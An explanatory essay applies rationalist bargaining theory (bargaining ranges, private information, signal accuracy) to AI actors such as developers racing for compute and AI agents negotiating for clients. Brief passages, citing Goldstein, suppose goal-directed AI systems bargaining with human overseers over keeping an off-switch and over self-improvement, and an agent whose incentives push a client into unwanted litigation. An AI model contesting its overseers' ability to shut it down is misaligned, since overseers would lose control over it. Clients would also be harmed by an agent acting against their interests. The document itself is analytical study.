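# How information about relative strength affects bargaining and settlement between AI actors

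## Relative strength and the deals it makes possible

Bargaining theory is about how two parties divide something they both want when each has an alternative to agreeing. Often the alternative is a fight, such as a war, a lawsuit or a race to build something first. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they usually do better to agree on a division beforehand. The division each will accept depends on how it expects the fight to go. Political scientists worked out much of this theory to explain wars, but it also applies to disputes between *AI actors*, meaning AI agents acting for people, AI systems with goals of their own, and the developers and states whose strength depends on AI.

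Here, the *contest* is the costly fight, race or competition that decides the matter if the parties do not agree. *Relative strength* is the probability that a given side would win it. A *settlement* is an agreed division that replaces the contest or ends it partway through. These terms apply to both lawsuits and wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also puts the two under one heading. It counts as conflict any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others.

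### Who bargains, and over what

AI agents already bargain for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long experiment in December 2025, copies of the company's Claude model bought and sold the belongings of employees in its San Francisco office. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they closed 186 deals, on goods from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. No contest followed if a seller got no acceptable offer, since the seller simply kept the item, but when an agent fails to settle a legal claim, its client goes to court. Hammond and colleagues point to agents that trade assets worth millions of dollars and to others that recommend actions to commanders in battle.

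An AI system with goals of its own is, for now, a more speculative bargainer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason about what their opponents will do, and have roughly human-level power. He suggests that such a system and its human overseers might dispute whether people keep an off-switch and whether the system may improve itself.

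The United States and China could already bargain over how to divide computing power ("compute") and over limits on AI development and use. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports remarks by Scott Bessent that the agenda includes shared practices for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Bessent later said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA found no such commitment in any written statement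 from the talks.

Developers also compete for compute and market share, and the distinction between a developer and a state is not always clear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) observe that a government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, and that a rival may believe a company and a government have close ties even when they do not. They cite research on how Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. A company's test results can therefore change what a foreign government thinks of the United States.

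### The bargaining range

The standard model of such disputes comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why two sides that both know war is damaging don't agree on the likely result and skip the war. In the model, sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1 that they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from fighting. In the simplest version, which has *complete information*, both sides know all of these numbers.

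Each side first works out its *no-deal value*, the payoff it expects if bargaining fails. For A this is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. For B it is 1 − p − cB. Let x be the share a settlement would give A, and assume each side values a share at its face amount.

- A accepts if x is at least p − cA.
- B keeps 1 − x, and accepts if that is at least 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is at most p + cB.

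Every share from p − cA to p + cB is therefore at least as good as the contest for both sides, and every share strictly between those limits is better. This is the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, exactly the amount that the contest would have burned. (Close to p = 0 or p = 1 the formula can give a limit below 0 or above 1. No share can go there, so the range is cut short, but it never disappears.)

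In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

An AI case works the same way. Suppose two developers, A and B, want the same block of compute, and the owner will give all of it to whichever first builds a model that meets a given specification. They can race for it or agree on a split. Racing would cost each developer a tenth of what the block is worth, so cA = cB = 0.1. The table shows the result for a strong A and for a weak one.

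| Probability that A wins the race | A's no-deal value | B's no-deal value | Shares for A that both sides accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

When the agreed value of p falls by 0.3, both ends of the range fall by 0.3. Each end is p plus or minus a constant, so any change in A's chances that both sides accept shifts the range by the same amount without changing its width.

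The two ranges in the table don't overlap. If A gets a share of 0.7, both sides prefer the deal to racing when A is strong, but when A is weak, B is left with 0.3 when it could expect 0.5 from racing. If A gets 0.4, a strong A will race, because racing is worth 0.6 to it. A single division can suit both levels of strength only if the gap between them is no larger than the combined costs of racing, cA + cB. Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs total 0.2. If racing cost each side 0.15 instead, the ranges would run from 0.55 to 0.85 and from 0.25 to 0.55, so they would meet at 0.55. The higher the costs, the less precisely the parties need to know p to find terms.

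### Why a weak party can settle

The width of the range does not depend on p, so in the model neither lopsided nor even strength makes conflict more likely, although people often expect one or the other to do so. If A has only a 0.2 chance of winning the race, the range for its share runs from 0.1 to 0.3. A share in that range is poor for A but better than racing, so A will accept it if it knows its chances.

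A deal can be better for both sides even when each expects to gain from fighting. At p = 0.5, each developer has a no-deal value of 0.4, but an equal split gives each of them 0.5. Fearon directs much of his argument at the many scholars who had treated a war as explained once they had shown that each side expected benefits greater than its costs. He replies that they still had to show why the two sides missed a bargain that was better for both. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, argue more generally that the balance of power and the distribution of resources cannot explain a war without some account of why bargaining failed. The accounts Fearon finds most convincing are private information, which one side has a motive to misrepresent, and deals that one side could not trust the other to keep.

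A very weak party may get little from a deal, however. The model treats p and the costs as separate numbers, but in practice they may move together. Goldstein notes that the costs of conflict shrink as the disparity in power becomes extreme, and he compares the limiting case to people stepping on ant-hills. If B can crush A at almost no cost to itself, then p and cB are both close to zero, and so is the most that B will concede. The model still predicts that a deal is available, but it doesn't measure fairness, and this deal would give A practically nothing.

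It also leaves out everyone except the two parties. Two sellers who divide a market between them have settled in the technical sense, but their customers pay higher prices. Hammond and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, collusion, and cite the German petrol market, where pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations.

### What the result assumes

The range exists because of some assumptions, and each of them can fail.

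Both sides can prefer a deal only if the contest is costly. If it costs nothing, the range shrinks to the single point x = p, where two parties that are indifferent to risk have no reason to prefer a deal to the contest. If one side benefits from the contest itself, its cost is negative and the range can vanish. Suppose A is strong (p = 0.7) and gains 0.15 from the race itself, perhaps because racing attracts investors. A then wants at least 0.85, but B will still concede no more than 0.8, so no deal is acceptable to both.

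Fearon assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Suppose instead that A values a share at its square, so that half the compute is worth only a quarter of the whole block to it. With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1, racing is worth 0.4 to A, so A would accept no less than about 0.63 of the compute. B will give up at most 0.6, so there is no deal. If A is cautious and values a share at its square root, it would settle for 0.16, and the range of possible deals becomes much wider.

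Fearon doubts that many state leaders have had the tastes of a compulsive gambler. That seems right for territory but less certain for AI. Patell and Guest describe how a small initial lead in capabilities could compound into a much larger one. A developer that believes this has a reason to value half the compute at less than half of the whole. It would then prefer an even chance of getting all the compute to a guaranteed half, without being reckless.

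The prize has to be divisible. If the owner of the compute insists on a single tenant, A's share can only be 0 or 1, and at p = 0.7 neither lies in the range. With costs of 0.1, the parties could then settle only if one of them had at least a 90% chance of winning, in which case the other would give up the whole prize. Usually there are ways around this. The tenant can pay the other developer off, or the two can trade the compute against another issue or draw lots. A draw weighted 70 to 30 gives each side the same odds as the race and saves both of them its cost. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who allotted construction contracts by lottery. But the loser may refuse to honour the draw, so Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are better understood as a commitment problem than as a separate explanation of war. Compute and market share are easy to divide, but an off-switch is not, because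 people either can shut the system down or cannot.

The model also assumes that each side is a single actor that both makes the decision and bears the consequences. Fearon deliberately sets aside wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A similar split could arise when AI agents act for people. An agent rewarded for winning large awards but not charged for legal fees would bargain as if a trial cost its client almost nothing, and would go to trial in cases that the client would rather have settled.

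### Strength, costs, skill and patience

People often call a party "strong" in a negotiation when they mean one of several different things. The model keeps them apart.

Relative strength is p and nothing else. It sets where the range lies.

*Willingness to bear costs* enters through cA and cB. Fearon measures these costs against the value of the prize, so they reflect how much a party cares as well as how much damage it would suffer. A race that costs $10 million is a cost of 0.1 for a developer that values the compute at $100 million, and 0.5 for one that values it at $20 million. A change in one side's cost moves only one end of the range. If a strong A's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the least it will accept rises from 0.6 to 0.68, while B's limit stays at 0.8. Baliga and Sjöström stress the distinction between capabilities, which determine who is likely to win, and preferences, which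 determine how a party feels about the possible outcomes. They show that a share exactly equal to p is better for both sides than the contest whenever both costs are positive. Parties that agree on p can therefore find an acceptable division without knowing how much the other minds fighting. Parties that know each other's costs but disagree about p have no comparable shortcut.

*Bargaining skill* is the ability to get good terms by negotiating well, and it decides where in the range the settlement falls. Baliga and Sjöström show that in the extreme case, where one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and information is complete, that side takes the whole surplus and leaves the other with only what the contest would have given it. A strong A gets 0.8 if it makes the offer and 0.6 if B does, a difference of a fifth of the prize with no change in strength. An outsider therefore cannot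 infer strength from the terms of a deal. With costs of 0.1 on each side, a share of 0.8 is consistent with any p from 0.7 to 0.9. Bargaining skill is not evidence of strength either, so an AI agent that haggles very well over a snowboard has given no evidence about who would win a race, a lawsuit or a war.

Skilled bargainers can also overreach. If A holds out for 0.8 and B for 0.4, each is demanding the most the other would concede, but the demands add up to 1.2 and cannot both be met. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes there is no private information, and it still has to allow for incompatible demands like these.

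*Patience* is how little a party loses by waiting for an agreement. Fearon's basic model leaves out time, so it can't represent patience, but real negotiations take time. Suppose each week of talks reduces B's payoff by 0.02 and A's by nothing, and the two are close to agreeing on a share of 0.7 for A. A can ask for 0.72 instead. If B expects that refusing would restore the old terms a week later, it gains nothing by refusing, because it would lose as much from the delay as from the concession. Patience therefore works much as skill does, by moving the settlement within the range. A developer with plenty of cash may get good terms for this reason alone, even if its model is no better than its rival's.

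### When one side knows more than the other

So far both developers have known p. In practice A may have a model that it has shown to nobody, so B has to guess p. *Private information* is what A knows about its own strength or costs and B does not. Hammond and colleagues borrow an everyday example from economics, in which the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not. The seller of a good car would like to say so, but the seller of a bad one would say the same, so the buyer has no reason to believe either.

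B can instead use a *signal*, which is any observation that is more likely at one level of strength than at another. Suppose that developers with a 0.7 chance of winning the race usually pass a certain coding test and that developers with a 0.4 chance usually fail it. A pass is then a signal of strength, whether A published the result or B obtained it some other way. If both kinds of developer pass a test equally often, the result gives B no information about A's strength, however hard the test is.

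How much B needs such a signal depends on the two ranges. If B cannot tell whether A is strong or weak, an offer of 0.6 is safe because either would take it. But B would be conceding more than necessary to a weak A, which would have settled for 0.3. If B had known that A was weak, it would have raced rather than concede more than 0.5.

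## Uncertainty about strength and the risk of demanding too much

A party that has to guess the other side's strength can concede too much or demand too much, and demanding too much leads to contests. Suppose now that B is the developer with the unpublished model. B knows whether the model is good, but A has to guess. If it is good, B is strong and A has only a 0.4 chance of winning the race for the compute. If it is poor, B is weak and A's chance is 0.7. Racing still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A makes one offer, and if B refuses, they race.

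### A safe demand and a risky one

As before, racing is worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, so a strong B will let A have at most 0.5 of the compute and a weak B up to 0.8. (Assume B accepts when it has nothing to gain by refusing.) Only demands of 0.5 and 0.8 make sense for A. If A demands less than 0.5, it gets less than even a strong B would concede. If it demands something between 0.5 and 0.8, a strong B refuses, as it would at 0.8, and a weak B concedes less than it would have at 0.8. B refuses any demand above 0.8, whether it is strong or weak.

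Demanding 0.5 guarantees A 0.5 in both cases, but demanding 0.8 is a gamble. Let q be the probability A assigns to B being strong.

- With probability 1 − q, B is weak and accepts, and A gets 0.8.
- With probability q, B is strong and refuses, and A has to race a strong rival. That is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

On average the gamble is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q to A, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. So A takes the risk unless it thinks B is at least 60% likely to be strong. If A takes the risk, the race happens with probability q. At q = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.55 to A and ends in a race half the time.

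Neither side has made a mistake in these races. A strong B is right to refuse 0.2 when it can expect 0.5 from racing, and A knew that B might refuse. Once B has refused, A knows that B is strong, and both would now rather settle, with A getting a share of 0.4, than race. But if B expected A to follow a refusal with a softer offer, a weak B would also refuse the first offer and wait for the better one.

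The figure of 0.6 comes from comparing what A can win and lose by gambling. If B is weak, the higher demand gains A 0.3, which is the gap between the two levels of strength. If B is strong, A loses 0.2, which is the total that both sides waste by racing. All of this loss falls on A because a strong B gets 0.5 either way. The threshold is the gap divided by the sum of the gap and the total waste, or 0.3/0.5. A will therefore gamble at higher values of q when racing wastes less. If racing wasted only 0.02 per side, A would gamble at any q below about 0.88.

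If racing reduced each side's payoff by 0.15, both developers would accept a share of 0.55 for A, whether B was strong or weak. But A would demand 0.85 whenever q was below 0.5, because it would expect to do better by asking for more.

In the two-type example, the risk of a race climbs with q and then drops to zero at 0.6. The drop is sudden because the example has only two levels of strength. Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) uses a version in which the informed side's strength can lie anywhere in a range. If A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any number from 0.4 to 0.7, A's best demand is 0.6. B refuses it whenever A's true chance is below 0.5, which happens a third of the time.

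### Why B cannot simply say that it is strong

B could tell A how good its model is before A makes the offer, but A would have little reason to believe it. If A did believe the message, a weak B could claim to be strong and get 0.5 of the compute instead of 0.2. A strong B has less reason to make the claim, because it would get 0.5 whether or not it raced and so gains nothing by being believed.

A could try to discourage lying by sometimes racing even when B claims to be strong. Suppose A races with probability r after such a claim and otherwise settles for 0.5. If B is weak and lies, it gets 0.2 when A races and 0.5 when A settles, for an average of 0.5 − 0.3r. To make honesty worthwhile, A has to offer B that much when B admits to being weak. Averaged over the cases where B is strong and where B is weak, A's payoff is 0.5 + r(0.3 − 0.5q).

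When q is below 0.6, the bracket is positive, so A does best with r = 1. This means racing every B that claims to be strong, which amounts to making the risky demand. When q is above 0.6, A does best with r = 0, which is the safe demand. Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, proves more generally that a side that lacks the information but can set any bargaining procedure does no better than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

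All this assumes that B can only make unverified claims about its strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have often found easy ways to prove theirs. In 1887, during difficult negotiations, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. Such a document is verifiable, and a weak party with no treaty cannot make the same disclosure.

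### What no bargaining procedure can fix

The example has one offer and one reply. Real negotiations may have many rounds or a mediator, which raises the question of whether a better procedure could remove the risk. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) derive results that hold for every procedure. They use the *revelation principle*, a theorem that lets them replace any procedure with a simple one in which each party reports its strength, has no reason to lie, and gets the same result as in the original procedure.

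Their argument can be followed with the two developers. Suppose some procedure never ends in a race.

1. B's payoff is then just its share of the compute, and its share depends on what B does in the talks. A weak B can do whatever a strong B would do, so both must get the same share on average.
2. A strong B can always walk away and race for 0.5. The common share must therefore be at least 0.5, which leaves A with at most 0.5.
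3. A can walk away too. It doesn't know B's strength, so its chance of winning is an average, 0.7 − 0.3q, and racing is worth 0.6 − 0.3q to it.

A expects 0.6 − 0.3q from racing, where q is the probability it assigns to B being strong. A will stay only if this is no more than 0.5, so q must be at least one third. If q is lower, no procedure can guarantee that they settle. At q = 0.2, for example, A expects 0.54 from racing and a strong B expects 0.5, which together exceed the whole block.

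For any set of possible strengths, Fey and Ramsay define a critical value for the combined costs of fighting, which is 0.3(1 − q) in the example. If the costs are below this value, every procedure carries some risk of war. If they are at or above it, at least one peaceful procedure exists. The one Fey and Ramsay use gives the parties the same fixed division, whatever the parties say about their strength.

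The existence of such a procedure does not guarantee peace. At q = 0.5, A and both kinds of B would accept any share for A between 0.45 and 0.5, so a mediator could avoid the race by proposing 0.48. But if A sets the terms, it demands 0.8, because that gives it 0.55 on average, which is more than 0.48. For q between one third and 0.6, A therefore risks a race that could be avoided. Fey and Ramsay find the same gap in Reed's model. If all strengths in the range are equally likely, the critical value for costs is half the width of the range, but a single offer is free of risk only when costs are at least the full width.

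An outsider can also prevent conflict with a subsidy large enough to cover the difference between the critical value and the combined costs. At q = 0.2 this difference is 0.04, so the owner of the compute could prevent the race by offering to add 4% to the block if the developers reach an agreement. Fey and Ramsay note that the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize when the gap in strength is larger and costs are very low.

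Another of their results is that when strength is private information, a strong party can expect to do better than a weak one only if there is some chance of a contest. A procedure that always ends in agreement therefore gives a party nothing extra for strength it cannot prove.

These results describe what fully rational parties would do, and they depend on several assumptions. Agreements must be voluntary, so that either side can reject a settlement and fight at any stage. Both sides must start from the same probabilities, which here means that B knows A's q. What one side knows about its own strength must also carry no information about what the other side knows.

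The first assumption suits states, since no court can hold them to a bargain. It suits two companies less well, because they could avoid the problem by signing an enforceable contract before B had trained its model, when neither had anything to hide. The last assumption looks doubtful for developers that follow the same published methods, because a good result at B would suggest that A has one too.

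### Who knows, and who makes the offer

So far, the side making the offer has been the one uncertain about relative strength. Leventoğlu also studies the opposite case, in which the side making the offer knows the strengths and the other side doesn't. The other side can then treat the offer as evidence of those strengths.

A is again the developer with the unpublished model. A wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, only A knows which, and A still makes the offer. If B knew the truth, it would concede 0.8 to a strong A and 0.5 to a weak one. A weak A would therefore like to pass for strong by demanding 0.8, but B often refuses that demand. In Leventoğlu's solution, a demand of 0.8 leads to a race 60% of the time. A weak A making that demand would get 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6, an average of exactly 0.5, so it would do no better than by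 openly asking for 0.5. The risk of a race makes the high demand believable because racing is less bad for a strong A, which averages 0.68 from the same demand.

This means a strong A sometimes ends up in a race, and it has a better option if B already thinks it is probably strong. A strong A and a weak A can then make the same moderate demand. B learns nothing about A's strength from the demand and accepts, because on average the offer is as good as racing. If B thinks A is 70% likely to be strong, the demand is 0.71 and B keeps 0.29. When A is in fact weak, B has accepted a deal it would have turned down had it known, since racing a weak A was worth 0.5 to B.

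The switch from one pattern to the other comes at the same threshold as before, 0.6. What differs is how often the parties race.

| Probability that the informed side is strong | Chance of a race if B is informed and A makes the offer | Chance of a race if A is informed and makes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Below the threshold, a race is 40% less likely when the side with the information also sets the terms. This is a reason to let the better-informed party propose, but the result covers an extreme case, since Leventoğlu assumes that one side has full control over how the bargaining works. When neither side has full control, the ordinary take-it-or-leave-it game has other equilibria, including some in which a weak A sometimes bluffs by making the same demand as a strong A. Leventoğlu concludes that this bluffing disappears once either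 side has full control.

### Unknown strength and unknown costs

B could also be hiding how much a race would harm it. Fey and Ramsay give a historical case of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

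B's own decision can look the same whether A is uncertain about B's strength or about B's cost. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning is 0.4, but B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.4. Racing is worth 0.5 to B if its cost is 0.1 and 0.2 if its cost is 0.4, the same values as for the strong and the weak B. A again chooses between demanding 0.5 and demanding 0.8, and the threshold is still 0.6.

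The two cases differ because information about B's costs changes only B's no-deal value, while information about B's strength changes A's as well. B's costs don't affect A's chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.3 to A whether those costs are high or low. Any share for A from 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore acceptable to everyone, whatever q is. If the unknown is B's strength, racing is worth 0.3 to A against a strong B and 0.6 against a weak one. An A that expects a weak rival has a good reason to insist on more, and when q is below one third, A's minimum exceeds the most a strong B would concede.

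For this reason Fey and Ramsay call uncertainty about costs relatively benign. If the parties agree on p, a procedure that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning always keeps the peace. Leventoğlu finds a second difference: when costs are hidden, the analysis is the same whichever side has the private information, because knowing A's costs would not help B estimate what it would get from a race.

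A country that doesn't know how much its opponent would lose by fighting can gain more on average by risking war than by splitting the prize equally. In Leventoğlu's example, two countries dispute a prize worth 20, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Country S would lose 2 by fighting. Country D would lose either 5 or 1, with equal probability, and only D knows which. An equal split would give each side 10 and avoid war for certain. But if S can set the terms, it can offer D only 6. D accepts if it would lose 5 by fighting, which leaves S with 14. If D would lose only 1, it refuses, and war is worth 8 to S. S therefore averages 11, which is better than the 10 it would get from an equal split.

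The comparison makes the gamble look slightly better than it is, because S could also keep 11 by offering 9, which both kinds of D would accept. Offering 5 is still better, since it gives S 11.5 on average. So hidden costs can also start a war. Fearon first identified the trade-off between safe and risky demands in a model where the unknown was the other side's willingness to fight.

### Is the danger greatest between near equals?

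Reed argues that uncertainty about strength is largest when two states are close to equal in power, and presents a model and statistical evidence that this makes militarised conflict more likely.

Two developers that both know p is 0.5 can agree on a split even though neither knows who will win the race, because they agree on the odds. Agreement is harder when they don't know p, and this problem is plausibly worse when they are nearly equal. Suppose a developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. If A believes that B has as much compute as A does, but B really has 10% more, A overrates its chances by 2.4 percentage points. If A has nine times as much compute as it thinks B has, the same 10% error makes A overrate its chances by only 0.9 points. This argument assumes that A's percentage error is about the same in both cases, but A may know far less about a small,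 secretive rival than about a large one.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, by contrast, expect states to be more careful, on average, when the outcome of a war is harder to predict, and they regard the balance of power as an imprecise measure of that uncertainty. Caution has a large effect in the two-type example. If A values a share of the compute at its square root, so that the first half is worth much more to it than the second, A gambles only when q is below about 0.32. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes the link between equal power and war as a misleading former consensus, because two states in a dispute do not act in isolation.

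Historical data may never settle this question. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that uncertainty must be present before peace as well as before war, or it would not be uncertainty. At q = 0.5, A makes the same demand every time, and half of the cases end in a race. An observer who knew only what A knew could not have predicted which ones.

Researchers can at least fix the odds in a laboratory. In one experiment, 144 students at the University of Virginia bargained in pairs over $10, with a new random partner in each of ten rounds. The first player demanded a share. The second could accept or make a counteroffer, but a counteroffer could divide only $9. If the first player rejected it, a random draw gave one of them the whole $9, and both paid $2 for the conflict. Both players knew the first player's chance of winning the draw, which was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

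Since nobody had private information about strength, the theory predicts no conflict. With a 0.8 chance of winning, for instance, fighting was worth 0.8 × $9 − $2 = $5.20 to the first player. Offers were in whole dollars, so the second player would have to offer $6 and could keep only $3. The first player could therefore safely demand $7 at the start. For the weaker positions, the predicted demands were $5, $3 and $1.

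Demands rose with the chance of winning, but less steeply than predicted, and about a quarter of the interactions ended in conflict whether the odds were lopsided or nearly even. Much of this fits a model in which people make mistakes, and do so more often when they lose little by it. The model predicted roughly the right amount of conflict in the later rounds, though it missed a jump at the highest chance of winning.

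A quarter is a lot of conflict for a game with no hidden strength. Private information is therefore only one possible explanation for a failed negotiation, and the failure alone is poor evidence of it. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that equality is dangerous in itself, and two others suggest the opposite. Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, found that unequal power led to more repeated rejections. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that conflict was more likely under unequal power when the players chose their own demands, but that the balance of power made no difference when a mediator made the proposal. They attributed the extra conflict to strategic uncertainty, because each player has to guess what the other will demand. Reed's claim is about hidden strength, so these results don't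 settle it, but they do suggest that unequal power doesn't guarantee an easy agreement.

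## How a signal's accuracy changes demands and the chance of settlement

In the two-type example, A's demand depends only on whether it thinks B is more or less than 60% likely to be strong, so evidence about B's model can change the outcome only if it moves A's probability across 60%. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the model before A makes its offer and publishes one of two results, "strong" or "weak". The result is correct with probability a, the test's *signal accuracy*, whichever type B is. At a = 0.5 the result is no more informative than a coin toss, and at a = 1 it is always correct.

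### Updating on a test result

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability that A should hold once it has seen the result. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that B is strong divided by the probability that B is weak:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a given test result if B is strong, divided by the chance of the same result if B is weak. It is a/(1 − a) for a "strong" result and (1 − a)/a for a "weak" one. If the test is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), a "strong" result multiplies the odds that B is strong by 4, and a "weak" result divides them by 4.

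A's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so A demands 0.5 above that figure and 0.8 below it.

### When B is as likely to be strong as weak

If q = 0.5, the odds are 1. Without a test, A demands 0.8 and half of all cases end in a race. A test with a = 0.8 changes this as follows.

- After a "strong" result the odds are 4, so A thinks B is 80% likely to be strong. A demands 0.5, and B accepts.
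- After a "weak" result the odds are 1/4, so A thinks B is 20% likely to be strong. A demands 0.8, and B refuses if it is in fact strong.

A race now happens only when B is strong and the laboratory's result is wrong. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the test has cut the chance of a race from 50% to 10%.

The test leaves neither side worse off on average. A's average payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.6, and a strong B still gets 0.5. A weak B's average payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.26, because it gets 0.5 whenever the laboratory mistakes it for a strong one.

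A less accurate test may not change A's demand. A "strong" result raises the odds that B is strong to a/(1 − a), which is more than 1.5 only if a is above 0.6. With a = 0.55, A thinks B is slightly more likely to be strong after a "strong" result but makes the same demand, and half of all cases still end in a race.

### When B is probably strong

Now let q = 0.7, so the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Without a test, A plays safe and there is never a race. Suppose there is a test with accuracy a = 0.8. After a "strong" result, the odds rise to 9.33 and A still plays safe. After a "weak" result, the odds fall to 0.58, a probability of about 0.37, and A demands 0.8.

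The probability that B is strong but gets a "weak" result from the laboratory is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and each of these cases ends in a race. So a test that is right 80% of the time raises the chance of a race from zero to 14%.

The test has this effect only if a "weak" result brings the odds below 1.5. This requires 2.33 × (1 − a)/a < 1.5, which means a must be above about 0.61. Just above that point, the chance of a race jumps to 0.7 × 0.39, or about 27%. It then falls steadily to zero as the test becomes perfect.

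| Accuracy of the test | Chance of a race if q = 0.5 | Chance of a race if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.62 | 19% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Once the test is accurate enough to affect A's demand, the chance of a race is q(1 − a) in both columns. Without the test, A would have risked a race with every strong B at q = 0.5, so the test can only lower the chance of a race. At q = 0.7, A would have made an offer that every B accepts, so the test can only raise it.

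The more confident A is initially, the more accurate the test must be to change A's demand. At q = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1, and a "weak" result has to divide them by more than 6, which requires an accuracy of about 0.86.

Overall accuracy also matters less than the kind of mistake the laboratory makes. Suppose it never reports a strong model as weak but reports half of all weak models as strong. At q = 0.5 this test is right only 75% of the time, yet it removes the risk of a race. After a "weak" result A knows that B is weak, and after a "strong" result B is 67% likely to be strong, so A plays safe. The 80% test, which makes both kinds of mistake equally often, leaves a 10% risk.

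### Who gains from the test

At q = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the test makes a race more likely, but A still wants the test. With probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, B is weak and the laboratory correctly reports this. A then gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, an average gain of 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. With probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, B is strong but the laboratory reports it as weak. A then races and gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, an average loss of 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. A's net gain is 0.044 of the block.

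A strong B gets 0.5 either way, but a weak B now averages 0.26 instead of 0.5. B is weak with probability 0.3, so its expected loss is 0.072. A gains 0.044 of this, and races waste the other 0.028.

A would therefore give as much as 4.4% of the compute for a test that leaves the two developers worse off in total. The waste is largest when the test is barely accurate enough to use, just above a = 0.61, where A gains almost nothing from it but races destroy more than 5% of the block on average. A more accurate test is better for A and also reduces the risk of a race, so the danger comes from using a mediocre test when a good one is available or when having no test would have avoided a race.

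### Whether other models agree

*Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) shows that news can also raise the risk of war when strength can take any value in a range. In the model, the side making the offer first treats every value of its chance of winning, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. It then gets one piece of news, which is good with a probability equal to its true chance of winning.

If the combined cost of war is C, the probability of war without any news is 1 − C. After bad news it is 1 − 4C² (as long as C is less than one half), which is higher whenever C is below one quarter. With costs of 0.1 on each side, the risk rises from 80% to 84%. The side that receives bad news lowers its demand from 0.9 to 0.7, but its opponent is also likely to be stronger than it had thought, and the concession is too small to make up for that. Good news lowers the risk to about 67% at these costs, though it can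 raise the risk when the costs of war are very high.

Good and bad news are equally likely in this model, so the average risk after one signal is about 76%, which is lower than with no signal. The test at q = 0.7 raises the average risk instead.

Reed found that a side with a narrower range of beliefs is less likely to end up at war if its average estimate stays the same. Fey replies that new information also shifts the average, which changes the side's demand. In his model, a single signal of either kind reduces the variance of the side's belief by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18, but war can still become more likely because the demand changes.

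More signals don't help steadily. For any fixed number k, Fey shows that there are costs at which war becomes more likely with probability at least k/(k + 1). As the number of signals grows without limit, however, the risk goes to zero whatever the costs. The two-type example behaves unevenly as well. At q = 0.5, one 80% test leaves a 10% chance of a race, two such tests leave 18%, and three leave about 5%. The second test does harm because two conflicting results cancel out, which returns A to q = 0.5, where it gambles. (These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If both share a flaw, the second adds less than the formula suggests.)

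Fey also allows one offer before the signal and another after it, so a weak B could settle before the test and keep its weakness hidden. In his solution, no B accepts the first offer. Only the weakest would want to, so the side making the offer does better by asking for so much that even they refuse.

Fey describes a related model by Arena and Wolford (2012), in which a country chooses how much to spend on arms and on intelligence about its opponent. Spending more on intelligence makes the signal more accurate. The country can rationally choose a level of spending even though the resulting signal may make war more likely than if it had gathered no intelligence. Similarly, in the worked example, A wants the test despite the races it causes.

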